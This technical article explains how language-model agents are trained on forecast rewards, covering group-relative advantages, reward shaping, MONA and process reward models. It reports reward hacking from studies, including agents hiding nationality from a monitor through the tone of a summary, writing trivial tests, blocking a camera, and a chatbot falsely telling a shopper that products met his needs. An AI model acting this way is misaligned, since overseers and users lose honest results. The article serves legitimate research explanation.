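# Rewarding language-model agents with predicted rather than observed outcomes

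## Why an agent might be rewarded for a forecast

A language-model agent is a language model that calls software tools and uses the results to keep working until it finishes a task. Developers train these agents by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. When the outcome of an attempt arrives long afterwards or costs too much to collect, developers can base the reward on a prediction of the outcome instead.

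A company that sells software subscriptions might use an agent to answer its support mail. A customer writes that the company has charged her twice. The agent looks up her account, issues a refund and replies. The company wants to know whether she will still be a subscriber in 90 days. If it trained the agent on that outcome, it would have to wait 90 days to learn how good each reply was. But it has years of old conversations and knows which of those customers stayed. Given the new conversation, a model trained on these records can estimate in seconds that she has, say, a 0.8 chance of staying.

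Her subscription on day 90 is the *outcome*, the real-world result the developer cares about. The model that returned 0.8 is an *outcome predictor*. A reward computed from the 0.8 is a *predicted reward*, and one computed on day 90 from what she did is an *observed reward*.

### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) uses the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. At each moment, it turns the heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. It switches the heater at random at first, but over many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold. The rule it uses to choose an action based on the temperature is called its *policy*. A policy gives each possible action a probability, so training can change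 the thermostat's behaviour by small amounts.

For an agent, the policy is the language model itself. The situation is all the text so far (the customer's message, the account records, whatever the agent has already written), and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the customer's message to the agent's last action. The *reward* is a number that scores the rollout. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the usual setting for tasks with checkable answers, in which the reward comes only at the end. The *update* then changes the model's weights slightly to make the text of good rollouts more probable and the text of bad ones less so.

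"Good" here needs a standard of comparison. Older methods often trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect from a given point, and measured the rollout against that. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with the second network. Its method, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the standard. In the simplest form, a rollout's *group-relative advantage* is

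advantage = its own reward − mean reward of the group.

Suppose the agent drafts four replies to the customer with the double charge, and the four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so each reply that earned 1 has an advantage of +0.5 and each that earned 0 has −0.5. The update raises the probability of every token in the successful replies and lowers it in the others, whether or not a particular token affected the result. The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.5, which would turn the advantages into +1 and −1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) dropped the division because it puts extra weight on questions where nearly all the rollouts succeed or nearly all fail.

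If all four attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the model's training. This happens often. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler where a language model does the buying for 90 days. To train a model, they restored the simulation to a saved morning late in the 90 days and had the model play to the end four times. An attempt earned 1 if it ran without error and made more profit than an earlier run from the same morning, and 0 otherwise. In 8 of the 16 groups, all four attempts earned the same reward.

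Because each rollout is scored against its group, an unusual reward for one also changes what the others learn. Bansal and colleagues tried using dollars of profit as the reward, with a crashed run counted as a loss of $65,000. One crash lowered the group's baseline so much that the surviving runs received large positive advantages even when they had trailed the earlier run by more than $3,000. Over the first few updates, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the win-or-lose reward. The researchers consider the distorted advantages a plausible but unproven explanation, since the two training recipes differed in more than the reward. Still, in any group of four, an error in one estimate changes all four advantages.

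### Why not wait for the real outcome

Much training needs no forecast because the observed reward is available as soon as the rollout ends. For example, a program can compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the tests on a piece of code. Training on outcomes such as subscriptions can require a forecast, for several reasons that often occur together.

The simplest reason to reward an agent for a forecast is that the real outcome arrives late. In SMB Bench, the agent supplies restaurants and caterers, some of which react gradually when deliveries fall short. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, the wholesaler loses two thirds of the account's volume. The grader calculates profit only once, after the last day of the quarter. A simulator can run through those 90 days quickly, but a real company can't. The training run at the wholesaler had four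 updates, and a support agent that waited 90 days before each update would need 360 days to complete the same number. The company could keep training while it waited, but the results would then describe replies written by an older version of the agent.

Collecting real outcomes can also be expensive and can harm the people involved. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, where the outcome is whether the product a person buys meets that person's needs. The training needed 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. Collecting them from real people would have meant letting shoppers spend money on products recommended by a half-trained chatbot and live with what they bought. *RLHS* cites "material and ethical difficulties" in doing this, and it simulated the shoppers and the purchases.

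Even a human opinion, with no consequence attached, has a price. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent to reproduce figures from scientific papers and paid experts £150 for each set of attempts they ranked. The 117 rankings they collected come to about £17,500 before bonuses. They used these to check a language-model judge, and it was the judge that supplied the reward in training. (Where the outcome is the result of an experiment, the cost of executing it comes on top.)

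Attribution is the harder problem. The customer with the double charge may stay because the reply was good, because her contract runs for a year, or because moving her data elsewhere is a nuisance. A single 1 on day 90 doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The company can also send her only one of the agent's four drafts, so it never observes whether she would have stayed after the other three. With a real customer, it therefore can't make the comparison that the group-relative advantage depends on.

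Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by replay. Their four continuations start from the same morning and face the same chance events afterwards, so any difference in profit comes from what the agent did. Even so, the effect of training on profit was uncertain. On a business held back for testing, the trained model made $1,489 more profit a quarter than the untrained one, with a standard error of $1,133.

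Without replay, one has to compare different customers. In one of the wholesaler runs, an agent guaranteed full deliveries to two accounts on day 2. By day 10 those two were ordering as before, while orders from the four unprotected accounts had roughly halved, and the agent extended the guarantee to all six that morning. In 323 simulated quarters with customers who reacted to short deliveries, the models connected falling orders with their own shortfalls in their notes or reasoning in only 69 (21.4%). In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the decline to outside demand on day 33 and switched on full protection on day 71, though it could have queried the delivery records at any time. A developer deciding which rollout deserves credit for a renewal faces much the same problem, usually with worse records.

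An outcome predictor removes the delay and most of the cost. It can also score all four drafts for the same customer, which restores the comparison between them, but this may not solve the attribution problem. If the company's staff gave refunds mainly to loyal customers in the past, a predictor trained on those records may learn to associate refunds with renewals. It will then favour drafts that offer refunds, whether or not refunds make customers more likely to renew.

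### Outcome, prediction, surrogate and rating

Four different numbers can serve as the support agent's reward, and people often confuse them.

The outcome is what happens on day 90. A prediction is an earlier estimate of that outcome, and it can turn out to be wrong. One customer leaving doesn't refute an estimated 0.8 probability of staying, but if half of all the customers given that estimate leave, the predictor is poorly calibrated.

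A *surrogate* is an early measurement that stands in for the outcome. For example, whether a customer reopens a support ticket within a week might stand in for whether they keep subscribing. The surrogate is observed, but using it as a reward assumes that an agent which keeps more tickets closed will also keep more subscribers. A similar assumption failed in early experiments by Bansal and colleagues, who trained an agent on daily scores for how well it restocked individual items. The scores rose but 90-day profit fell, because minimum-order fees, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash link one morning's purchases to the next.

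A *rating* is a judgment of how good the work looks now. The customer may give five stars when the chat closes, or a supervisor or another language model may score the reply. A rating is not a prediction, so it cannot later turn out to be true or false.

Ratings and outcomes can move in opposite directions, as the shopping experiment shows. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings that simulated shoppers gave straight after the conversation. They scored the true value of each outcome as 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked what the shopper required, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Ratings rose throughout training while true value fell below zero. One trained chatbot told a shopper that two products had the 8K resolution he needed, but neither did. The size of the effect may not carry over to a real shop, because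 the chatbots were small (7 and 8 billion parameters) and another language model played the shoppers in training.

Liang and colleagues' explanation applies more broadly than the experiment. A person who rates advice before acting on it must guess the outcome, and bases that guess on what the adviser just said. The rating therefore depends on a forecast, which the agent being trained can distort through its advice. An outcome predictor that sees only the agent's reply can be misled in the same way.

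David Silver and Richard Sutton make a related objection in an essay that *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) excerpts. They use the term "human prejudgement" for an expert looking at an action and deciding whether it is good. They argue that an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They don't object to human reports of outcomes, such as someone saying a cake was tasty after eating it.

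Sometimes no outcome can be observed, so the reward has to come from a rating. Falck and colleagues call replication "inherently non-verifiable", since a good replication on a small budget has to be faithful to the original experiment and honestly done, and no later event shows whether it was. Their judge scored each attempt on five criteria and averaged the scores. But a model's opinion is weak evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI research systems verify their claims, puts it in the lowest band of its ranking, far below formal proof and executable tests. The survey mentions a chemistry system whose developers found that when GPT-4 judged its own results, it couldn't reliably tell correct ones from flawed ones.

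The reward model of ordinary preference training belongs with the ratings, though it is itself a predictor. In that kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to reproduce their choices. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

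P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If one reply scores a point higher than another, the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. Lambert describes this model as a replacement for the reward the environment would otherwise provide. For the support agent, it would predict which of two replies a paid rater likes better, and the rater can confirm or correct that prediction within minutes. Whether the customer stays affects the score only through any guess the rater made about it.

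The predictors in the table below differ mainly in how long a developer must wait to find out whether they were right. The developer can check a step score during training, but may not be able to check a citation forecast until several generations of the agent later.

| Predictor | What it reads | What it predicts | When the truth becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | A request and a finished answer | Which answer a rater would prefer | When a rater compares the answers |
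| Process reward model (scores each step) | An unfinished rollout, up to a given step | Whether the step is sound, or how likely the rollout is to succeed from there | On inspection of the step, or when the rollout ends and a check runs |
| Generative verifier (a language model that reasons in text, then gives a verdict) | A piece of work, usually finished | Whether the work will succeed | When a test, an expert or events settle it |
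| Model of research results | A proposed experiment | The result of the experiment | After the experiment has run, in hours or days |
| Citation predictor | A research idea or a paper | Later citations | After years |
| Simulated user | The conversation so far | What the user would say or do next | When a real user responds |
| Model of business results | A conversation and the customer's records | A renewal or a sale | After weeks or months; on day 90 for the support agent |

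## How a forecast becomes a training signal

An outcome predictor returns a number that a developer can use in four ways. The developer can give the agent the forecast as a single reward for the whole rollout, give it the forecast as a reward at every step, or reward it with the change in the forecast from one step to the next. The developer can also keep an observed reward and subtract the forecast from it as a baseline. Depending on the choice, the same forecasts can train an agent to do its work well or to prolong it unnecessarily.

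In the earlier example of the customer who was charged twice, the predictor gives her a 0.50 chance of staying before the agent does anything. The agent refunds the charge, and the forecast rises to 0.70. The agent then asks her for an invoice the company already holds, and the forecast falls to 0.60. When the agent explains what went wrong and apologises, the forecast rises to 0.90. Below, p₀ is the initial forecast, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the forecasts after the first, second and third steps.

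### One set of forecasts, four training signals

The simplest arrangement rewards the rollout with its last forecast and nothing else:

reward for the rollout = p₃ = 0.90.

Training then proceeds as it would with an observed reward. If the predictor is 0.1 too optimistic about every draft in a group, the error cancels when the developer subtracts the group's average, but errors that differ between drafts remain. A group provides no training signal when all its drafts receive the same reward. This happens less often with forecasts than with rewards of 1 or 0, because forecasts rarely tie, but the differences between them may be noise. Suppose four drafts receive 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79. If the developer also divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The highest and lowest drafts therefore get larger advantages, in absolute terms, than the +1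 and −1 that result when two of four customers are observed to stay and two to leave.

A developer who wants feedback during the rollout can pay out the forecast after each step:

reward for step t = pₜ.

The three steps earn 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.90 = 2.20. If the agent adds a fourth message that changes nothing, the forecast stays at 0.90 and the total rises to 3.10. The pointless request for an invoice earns 0.60 even though it lowered her chance of staying.

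In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems. They rewarded correct final answers and added a reward at each step equal to the chance that another model would solve the problem from there. The trained model learned to open its solutions with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which earned a reward because the other model could still succeed after it. Correct answers would have earned more, but the model never returned to producing them during training.

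The same problem arises with robots. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a model to estimate a robot's chance of success from recent camera images. They noticed that using this estimate as the reward at each step could favour long attempts, so they subtracted 1 from it. In the support example, the three steps would then earn −0.30, −0.40 and −0.10, and an idle fourth step would earn another −0.10. This removes the reward for padding, but it could lead an agent that decides when to stop to give up too early. At a forecast of 0.1, a further step that doesn't raise the forecast earns −0.9, so stopping may lose the least reward unless a reward for the outcome makes up for the difference.

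Rewarding changes in the forecast avoids both problems:

reward for step t = pₜ − pₜ₋₁.

The refund earns +0.20, the request for the invoice −0.10 and the explanation +0.30. The total is p₃ − p₀ = 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, because each intermediate forecast is added once and subtracted once. A step that leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing, and an agent can't gain reward by making things worse and then repairing them.

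Rollouts in a group that start from the same message share the same initial forecast, p₀, so their total rewards differ by exactly as much as their final forecasts do. Rewarding changes in the forecast therefore gives the agent the same goal as rewarding the final forecast. It also adds information about where in the rollout the forecast changed, which helps only if training credits steps separately instead of giving every token the same advantage.

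Wu and colleagues also prove that if the forecast success probabilities are correct for the current policy, the next forecast will on average equal the present one. Developers can use this as a rough check. If forecasts climb on average over a batch of rollouts, either the agent has become better than the one the predictor learned from or the forecasts are wrong.

In the fourth use, the forecast never becomes a reward. The developer waits for the observed reward and subtracts what the predictor expected before each step:

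advantage of step t = observed reward − pₜ₋₁.

The three steps have advantages of +0.50, +0.30 and +0.40 if the customer stays, and −0.50, −0.70 and −0.60 if she leaves. A predictor used this way is called a *critic*. It is the second network that group-relative training eliminated.

Errors in a critic do less damage than errors in a reward. The update multiplies each action's advantage by the gradient of that action's log-probability, which is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. This gradient averages to zero over the actions the policy might take, because their probabilities sum to 1. A baseline fixed before the action therefore does not change the average update, however wrong it is, though a bad one makes each update noisier.

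This protection weakens when developers don't run the rollout to its end. A common shortcut replaces the rewards still to come with the critic's next forecast, so the advantage of a middle step becomes pₜ − pₜ₋₁. The critic's errors then enter the update just as they do when the developer rewards changes in the forecast.

### Potential-based shaping and its limit

*Reward shaping* is the practice of adding rewards along the way. It can go wrong even without a learned predictor. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for steering away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

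Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. They attach a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to each state s the agent can be in. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With this addition, every policy that was optimal before is still optimal, and no new policy becomes optimal. If γ is 1 and the forecast is the potential, F is the change in the forecast. The converse also holds: for a developer who can assume nothing about how the environment behaves, no other extra reward on transitions carries the guarantee, apart from rescaling the original reward.

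Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), go through the short proof of the theorem. Let Q(s,a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this to Q(s,a) − Φ(s), because the potentials of all later states cancel. Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the ranking of actions in each state stays the same. Klassen adds that the best potential would be the expected total reward from acting optimally from that state onwards. With such a perfect forecast, a mistake would show up in the reward at the step where the agent made it.

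For the cancellation to work, the potential of a rollout's last state must be zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving, but it never leaves the last state. In the support example, the developer must therefore subtract the final 0.90 when the outcome arrives. The extra rewards are then +0.20, −0.10, +0.30 and −0.90, which sum to −0.50 whatever the agent did. The observed 1 or 0 is added to this sum and determines which rollouts get more reward.

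Suppose the predictor gives a customer a 0.50 chance of staying before the agent sends one of two replies. Reply A hints at a discount that the company won't give. It raises the forecast to 0.90, but her true chance is 0.60. Reply B explains the mistake plainly, and both the forecast and the true chance are 0.70. The table shows the average reward for each reply.

| Reward | Reply A | Reply B | Training favours |
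|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Outcome plus changes, last forecast taken back | 0.10 | 0.20 | B |
| Outcome plus changes, last forecast kept | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
| Changes only, last forecast kept | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| Changes only, last forecast taken back | −0.50 | −0.50 | Neither |

When the reward includes the outcome and the developer subtracts the last forecast, B keeps its lead of 0.10 however bad the forecast for A is. That lead is no longer guaranteed once the forecast replaces the outcome, because the theorem only covers the best policy for the original reward, and here there is no original reward. The agent then learns to raise the last forecast, whether or not the higher forecast is accurate, unless the developer subtracts it, which leaves the agent no reward to learn from.

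For the company with the 90-day outcome, shaping can't remove the wait. It can only help the agent learn more from each outcome that arrives. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose estimates of future reward start at the potential. The forecast therefore sets the agent's starting estimates, and a poor one slows learning. The developer may retrain the predictor during training, which changes the potential. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to changing potentials in 2012, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts. At each step, the developer then subtracts the forecast the agent was credited with earlier, even if the retrained predictor would now give a different number.

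Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee. If the final potential is zero, all rollouts that miss the goal get the same total, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the final potential in place to speed up learning, the same arrangement that favoured reply A.

In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) train a classifier to tell the steps of successful robot attempts from those of failed ones, and add a capped version of its score to the observed outcome. They prove that a policy which maximises this sum also maximises the outcome, and in their experiments one robot-control model learned about twice as fast. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so whatever once led to success can do so again.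 This assumption fails for customers, who don't all respond to the same reply in the same way. It holds only roughly for real robots, but the method still worked on them.

### Progress measured by a separate prover

Setlur and colleagues wanted step rewards that would do more than preserve the best policy. Automatically labelled process reward models had so far improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over rewards for the final result. Their proposal is to reward each step by the change in the chance of success, but to measure that chance for a different model. This *prover* takes over the unfinished solution and tries to complete it. Its progress on a step is

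A(prover) = prover's success rate after the step − its success rate before the step.

The quantity that training uses for the step is then

Q(agent) + α × A(prover),

where Q(agent) is the agent's own chance of a correct final answer after the step and α is a weight.

The agent can't usefully be its own prover, because standard training on outcomes already credits each step with the change it makes to the agent's own chances of success. Adding that change again points the update in the same direction. Measured progress is close to zero when the prover is very weak or very strong, because it then fails or succeeds whatever step the agent takes.

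The effect is easy to calculate for a prover that tries K times and keeps a correct answer if it finds one. If each try succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. A step that raises q from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the prover's success rate by 0.25 when K = 4 (from 0.34 to 0.59), but by only 0.03 when K = 32 (from 0.97 to nearly 1.00). When Setlur and colleagues used the scores to guide a search through possible solutions, K = 4 did best, and both 2 and 32 did worse. Their theory gives a lower bound on how much the agent improves per update. The bound is higher when the prover distinguishes more sharply between the agent's possible steps, and lower when it ranks those steps very differently from how the agent's own chances of success would rank them.

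A prover can be weaker than the agent it helps to train. In reinforcement learning experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models on competition mathematics problems, a model with 2 billion parameters was the best prover both for an agent of its own size and for one with 9 billion. Agents trained with the added progress reward scored more than 7% higher on test problems than agents trained on outcomes alone, and they reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The agents overtook the provers within a few updates, but the gains continued.

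Potential-based shaping would not have produced these gains. Once a solution is complete, its chance of success is 1 or 0, so the prover's progress over the whole solution sums to the final result minus a constant. If training credited each step with all the progress that followed, the prover would have no effect on the average update. The prover makes a difference because each step gets credit only for its own progress, so good steps earn credit even in solutions that later fail. The method gives up strict neutrality for better exploration, and the checked answer remains in the reward to correct the prover's errors. The experiments don't cover the support agent's case, where no check is available and the reward would depend on the forecast alone.

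### Choosing forecasts when outcomes are available

The forecasts described so far replace outcomes that arrive late or cost too much to observe. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that for some future systems, developers should prefer an overseer's forecast even when they could observe the outcome. The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. When later results count towards the reward for an earlier step, training can find any strategy that connects the two, including strategies that no overseer would recognise as cheating.

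MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA differ in what each action is supposed to maximise:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without seeing what the action leads to, and training never credits earlier actions with later rewards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

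Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments and gave both methods the same rewards:

- **Writing code from tests.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.
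- **Reviewing loan applications.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch it. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without knowing nationality.
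- **Pushing boxes past a camera.** On a small grid, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

These tasks are simple, which limits the evidence. Both language-model tasks have only two steps, and in the coding task the researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. In the loan task, they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward in one run, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The results hardly changed, so the benefit in that task came from cutting off later rewards rather than from the quality of the approval. The box task tests approval more directly. When the researchers added noise to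 the overseer's forecasts, the agent behaved as intended less consistently. Letting the agent optimise over a few more steps often restored good performance, but increased the risk of cheating.

MONA reduces performance, because an agent that ignores later rewards will generally collect less of them. The usual example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who thought it a blunder would not have approved it. Silver and Sutton raise the same objection to human prejudgement, and Farquhar and colleagues accept it, saying that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

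The overseer's foresight limits the agent less than it seems to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Picking the best-rated action at every step can beat the expert's own choices, and judging a plan is usually easier than producing one. If the overseer had perfect foresight, the agent would be optimal. Whether strategies that no overseer can appreciate are more often brilliant or harmful depends on how reliable the reward is. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, but when a support agent is rewarded for forecast renewals, a surprising strategy's high score may well come from an error in the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and patch most cheating.

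MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The coding agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, and a chatbot could still win approval by flattery. Liang and colleagues addressed this kind of misleading advice by showing the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Farquhar and colleagues object that such hindsight brings back the incentive for multi-step cheating. They prefer to keep relying on the rater's foresight and to improve it in other ways, such as giving raters better tools.

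An experiment in the MONA paper supports the objection. It replaced the overseer's approval in the loan task with the result a frozen copy of the model got when it finished the job. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy towards the answer that the applicant's nationality implied. Many process reward models learn their scores from completed attempts like these, as does the model that produces Setlur and colleagues' progress scores, so they don't offer MONA's protection.

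More accurate predictors can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market about each loan summary. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high reward and bid the price up without explaining why. A renewal predictor trained only on old conversations between customers and staff carries less of this risk, because its training data doesn't show what the agent's own tricks lead to. If the company retrains it on the agent's conversations to keep it accurate, the reward begins to reflect the results of those tricks.

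## Step scores learned from sampled continuations

A process reward model learns from examples of good and bad steps. Lightman and colleagues recruited people to label steps in solutions to mathematics problems for the PRM800K dataset, but human labels are expensive. A cheaper method needs only problems with known answers. It continues a solution several times from a given step and counts how often the continuations reach the correct answer.

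Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed this for mathematics in *Math-Shepherd*. At about the same time, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) proposed it for logic questions as well in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*.

### From continuations to a trained model

Take a solution with ten steps. To label step 4, the developer keeps steps 1 to 4, throws away the rest and has a language model, the *completer*, finish the solution K times. The completer picks its words partly at random, so the continuations differ. A program compares each final answer with the known one. The developer can turn the results into a label in two ways:

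soft label = number of continuations with the correct answer / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation has the correct answer, otherwise 0.

If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The soft label is a *Monte Carlo estimate*, a probability estimated from random samples.

The developer labels the other steps and many other solutions in the same way, then trains a model on the labels. The model reads the problem and the solution up to step t and returns a score rₜ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one solution is

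loss = −Σ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)],

where yₜ is the label of step t and the sum runs over the steps. For a single step, the loss is lowest when the score equals the label. If the model can't tell a set of steps apart, the loss is lowest when it gives all of them their average label.

Jiao and colleagues train a model instead of using the counts directly because sampling continuations for every new step would take too long and each count is noisy. The trained model also doesn't need the answer, so it can score attempts at problems whose answers the developer doesn't have.

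### Noise and cost

If a step's true chance of success is p, the standard error of its soft label from K continuations is √(p(1 − p)/K). At p = 0.5 and K = 8 this is about 0.18, so labels of 0.375 and 0.625 are both common for the same step. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. The errors are random, though, so a model trained on many similar steps can average them out.

Averaging doesn't help with hard labels. A hard label equals 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a step with a 0.1 chance of success is labeled good about 57% of the time at K = 8 and 81% of the time at K = 16. At K = 8, the model therefore learns a score of about 0.57 for such steps, however much data it has. It learns about 0.94 for steps with a 0.3 chance of success and nearly 1 for steps with a 0.9 chance. Its scores separate steps with almost no chance of success from the rest, but they aren't probabilities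 of success.

Scoring a ten-step rollout with K = 8 continuations per step takes 80 continuations. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions with K = 8. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that those solutions average six or seven steps, which puts the total above 20 million continuations.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of continuations by searching only for the first error in a wrong solution. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If any continuation succeeds, the search assumes that the first half is sound and moves to the second. If all of them fail, it moves to the first half. Ten steps take three or four cuts, which at eight continuations per cut means 24 to 32 continuations instead of 80. For a solution of M steps, with K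 continuations per cut, the number grows with K log M instead of K × M.

Luo and colleagues' algorithm, OmegaPRM, also stores the continuations in a tree so that it can search them for errors later, giving priority to wrong answers that started from a promising point. They collected 1.5 million labels without human help and used the resulting scores to weight a vote among sampled answers. The accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 51% to 69.4%, though this gain combines the effects of the voting and the scores.

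The search relies on the completer never recovering from a real error. If it recovers with probability 0.1, then with K = 8 continuations, at least one succeeds 57% of the time, and the search then looks for the error in the wrong half.

### What the label measures

The label measures how likely one particular completer is to reach the right answer from a given point, not whether the step is correct. A capable completer may recover from a wrong step, which gives that step a good label, while a weak one may fail after a correct step.

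Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels and found that they agreed on only 61–67% of steps. Larger completers were no better. Agreement was 63% for a general model with 32 billion parameters and 67% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much this matters for the trained model. They labelled the same 860,000 examples twice, once from continuations and once by having a 72-billion-parameter language model judge each step. They trained one process reward model on each set of labels and a third on human labels from PRM800K.

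They then gave the models two tests. In ProcessBench, a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't score well by passing or failing every solution. In the other test, the model chose the best of eight solutions to each problem, and only the final answer counted.

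| Source of the labels | Training examples | Finding errors (ProcessBench F1) | Choosing among eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests. The human labels come from different solutions, so only the first two rows compare labels on identical data. The differences in the last column are also small. The reversal still makes sense, because a model trained on continuations has learned to predict whether the final answer will be right, which is all the second test measures, but has learned much less about the reasoning. Among ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, the model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% on average, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on the labels from *Math-Shepherd*.

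The table probably understates how well continuation labels work for choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by multiplying its step scores. That is reasonable if each score is the probability that one step is correct, but a score learned from continuations is a forecast that already takes the earlier steps into account. In the example of the customer with the double charge, the forecasts after the three steps were 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90. The best estimate of her chance of staying is the last forecast, 0.90, and the product of all three, 0.38, isn't the probability of any event. When Zhang and colleagues used only the last score, the models trained on continuations chose better answers. With multiplied scores, none of the three models did as well as a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

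Zhang et al. and Xie et al. treat dependence on the completer as a defect because they want to know whether each step is correct. This dependence is less of a problem for a developer who wants to forecast an outcome, since the developer needs the chance of success. However, it must be the chance that the agent in training will succeed, which changes with every update. Labels from an old completer will be too low for steps that the improved agent could now build on.

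### Cleaner labels

Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the 860,000 examples, and a model trained on those found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They then filtered 3 million examples down to 1.5 million. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. When choosing among eight answers, it was right 67.6% of the time, finally beating the majority vote.

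After this filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried calling a step good only if more than a set number of its eight continuations succeeded, and results worsened as they raised that number from one to seven. A correct step early in a difficult problem may have a success rate of only 0.2, so a soft label makes it look mostly wrong, even though 0.2 is the right forecast. The best labels for finding errors are therefore not the best for forecasting success.

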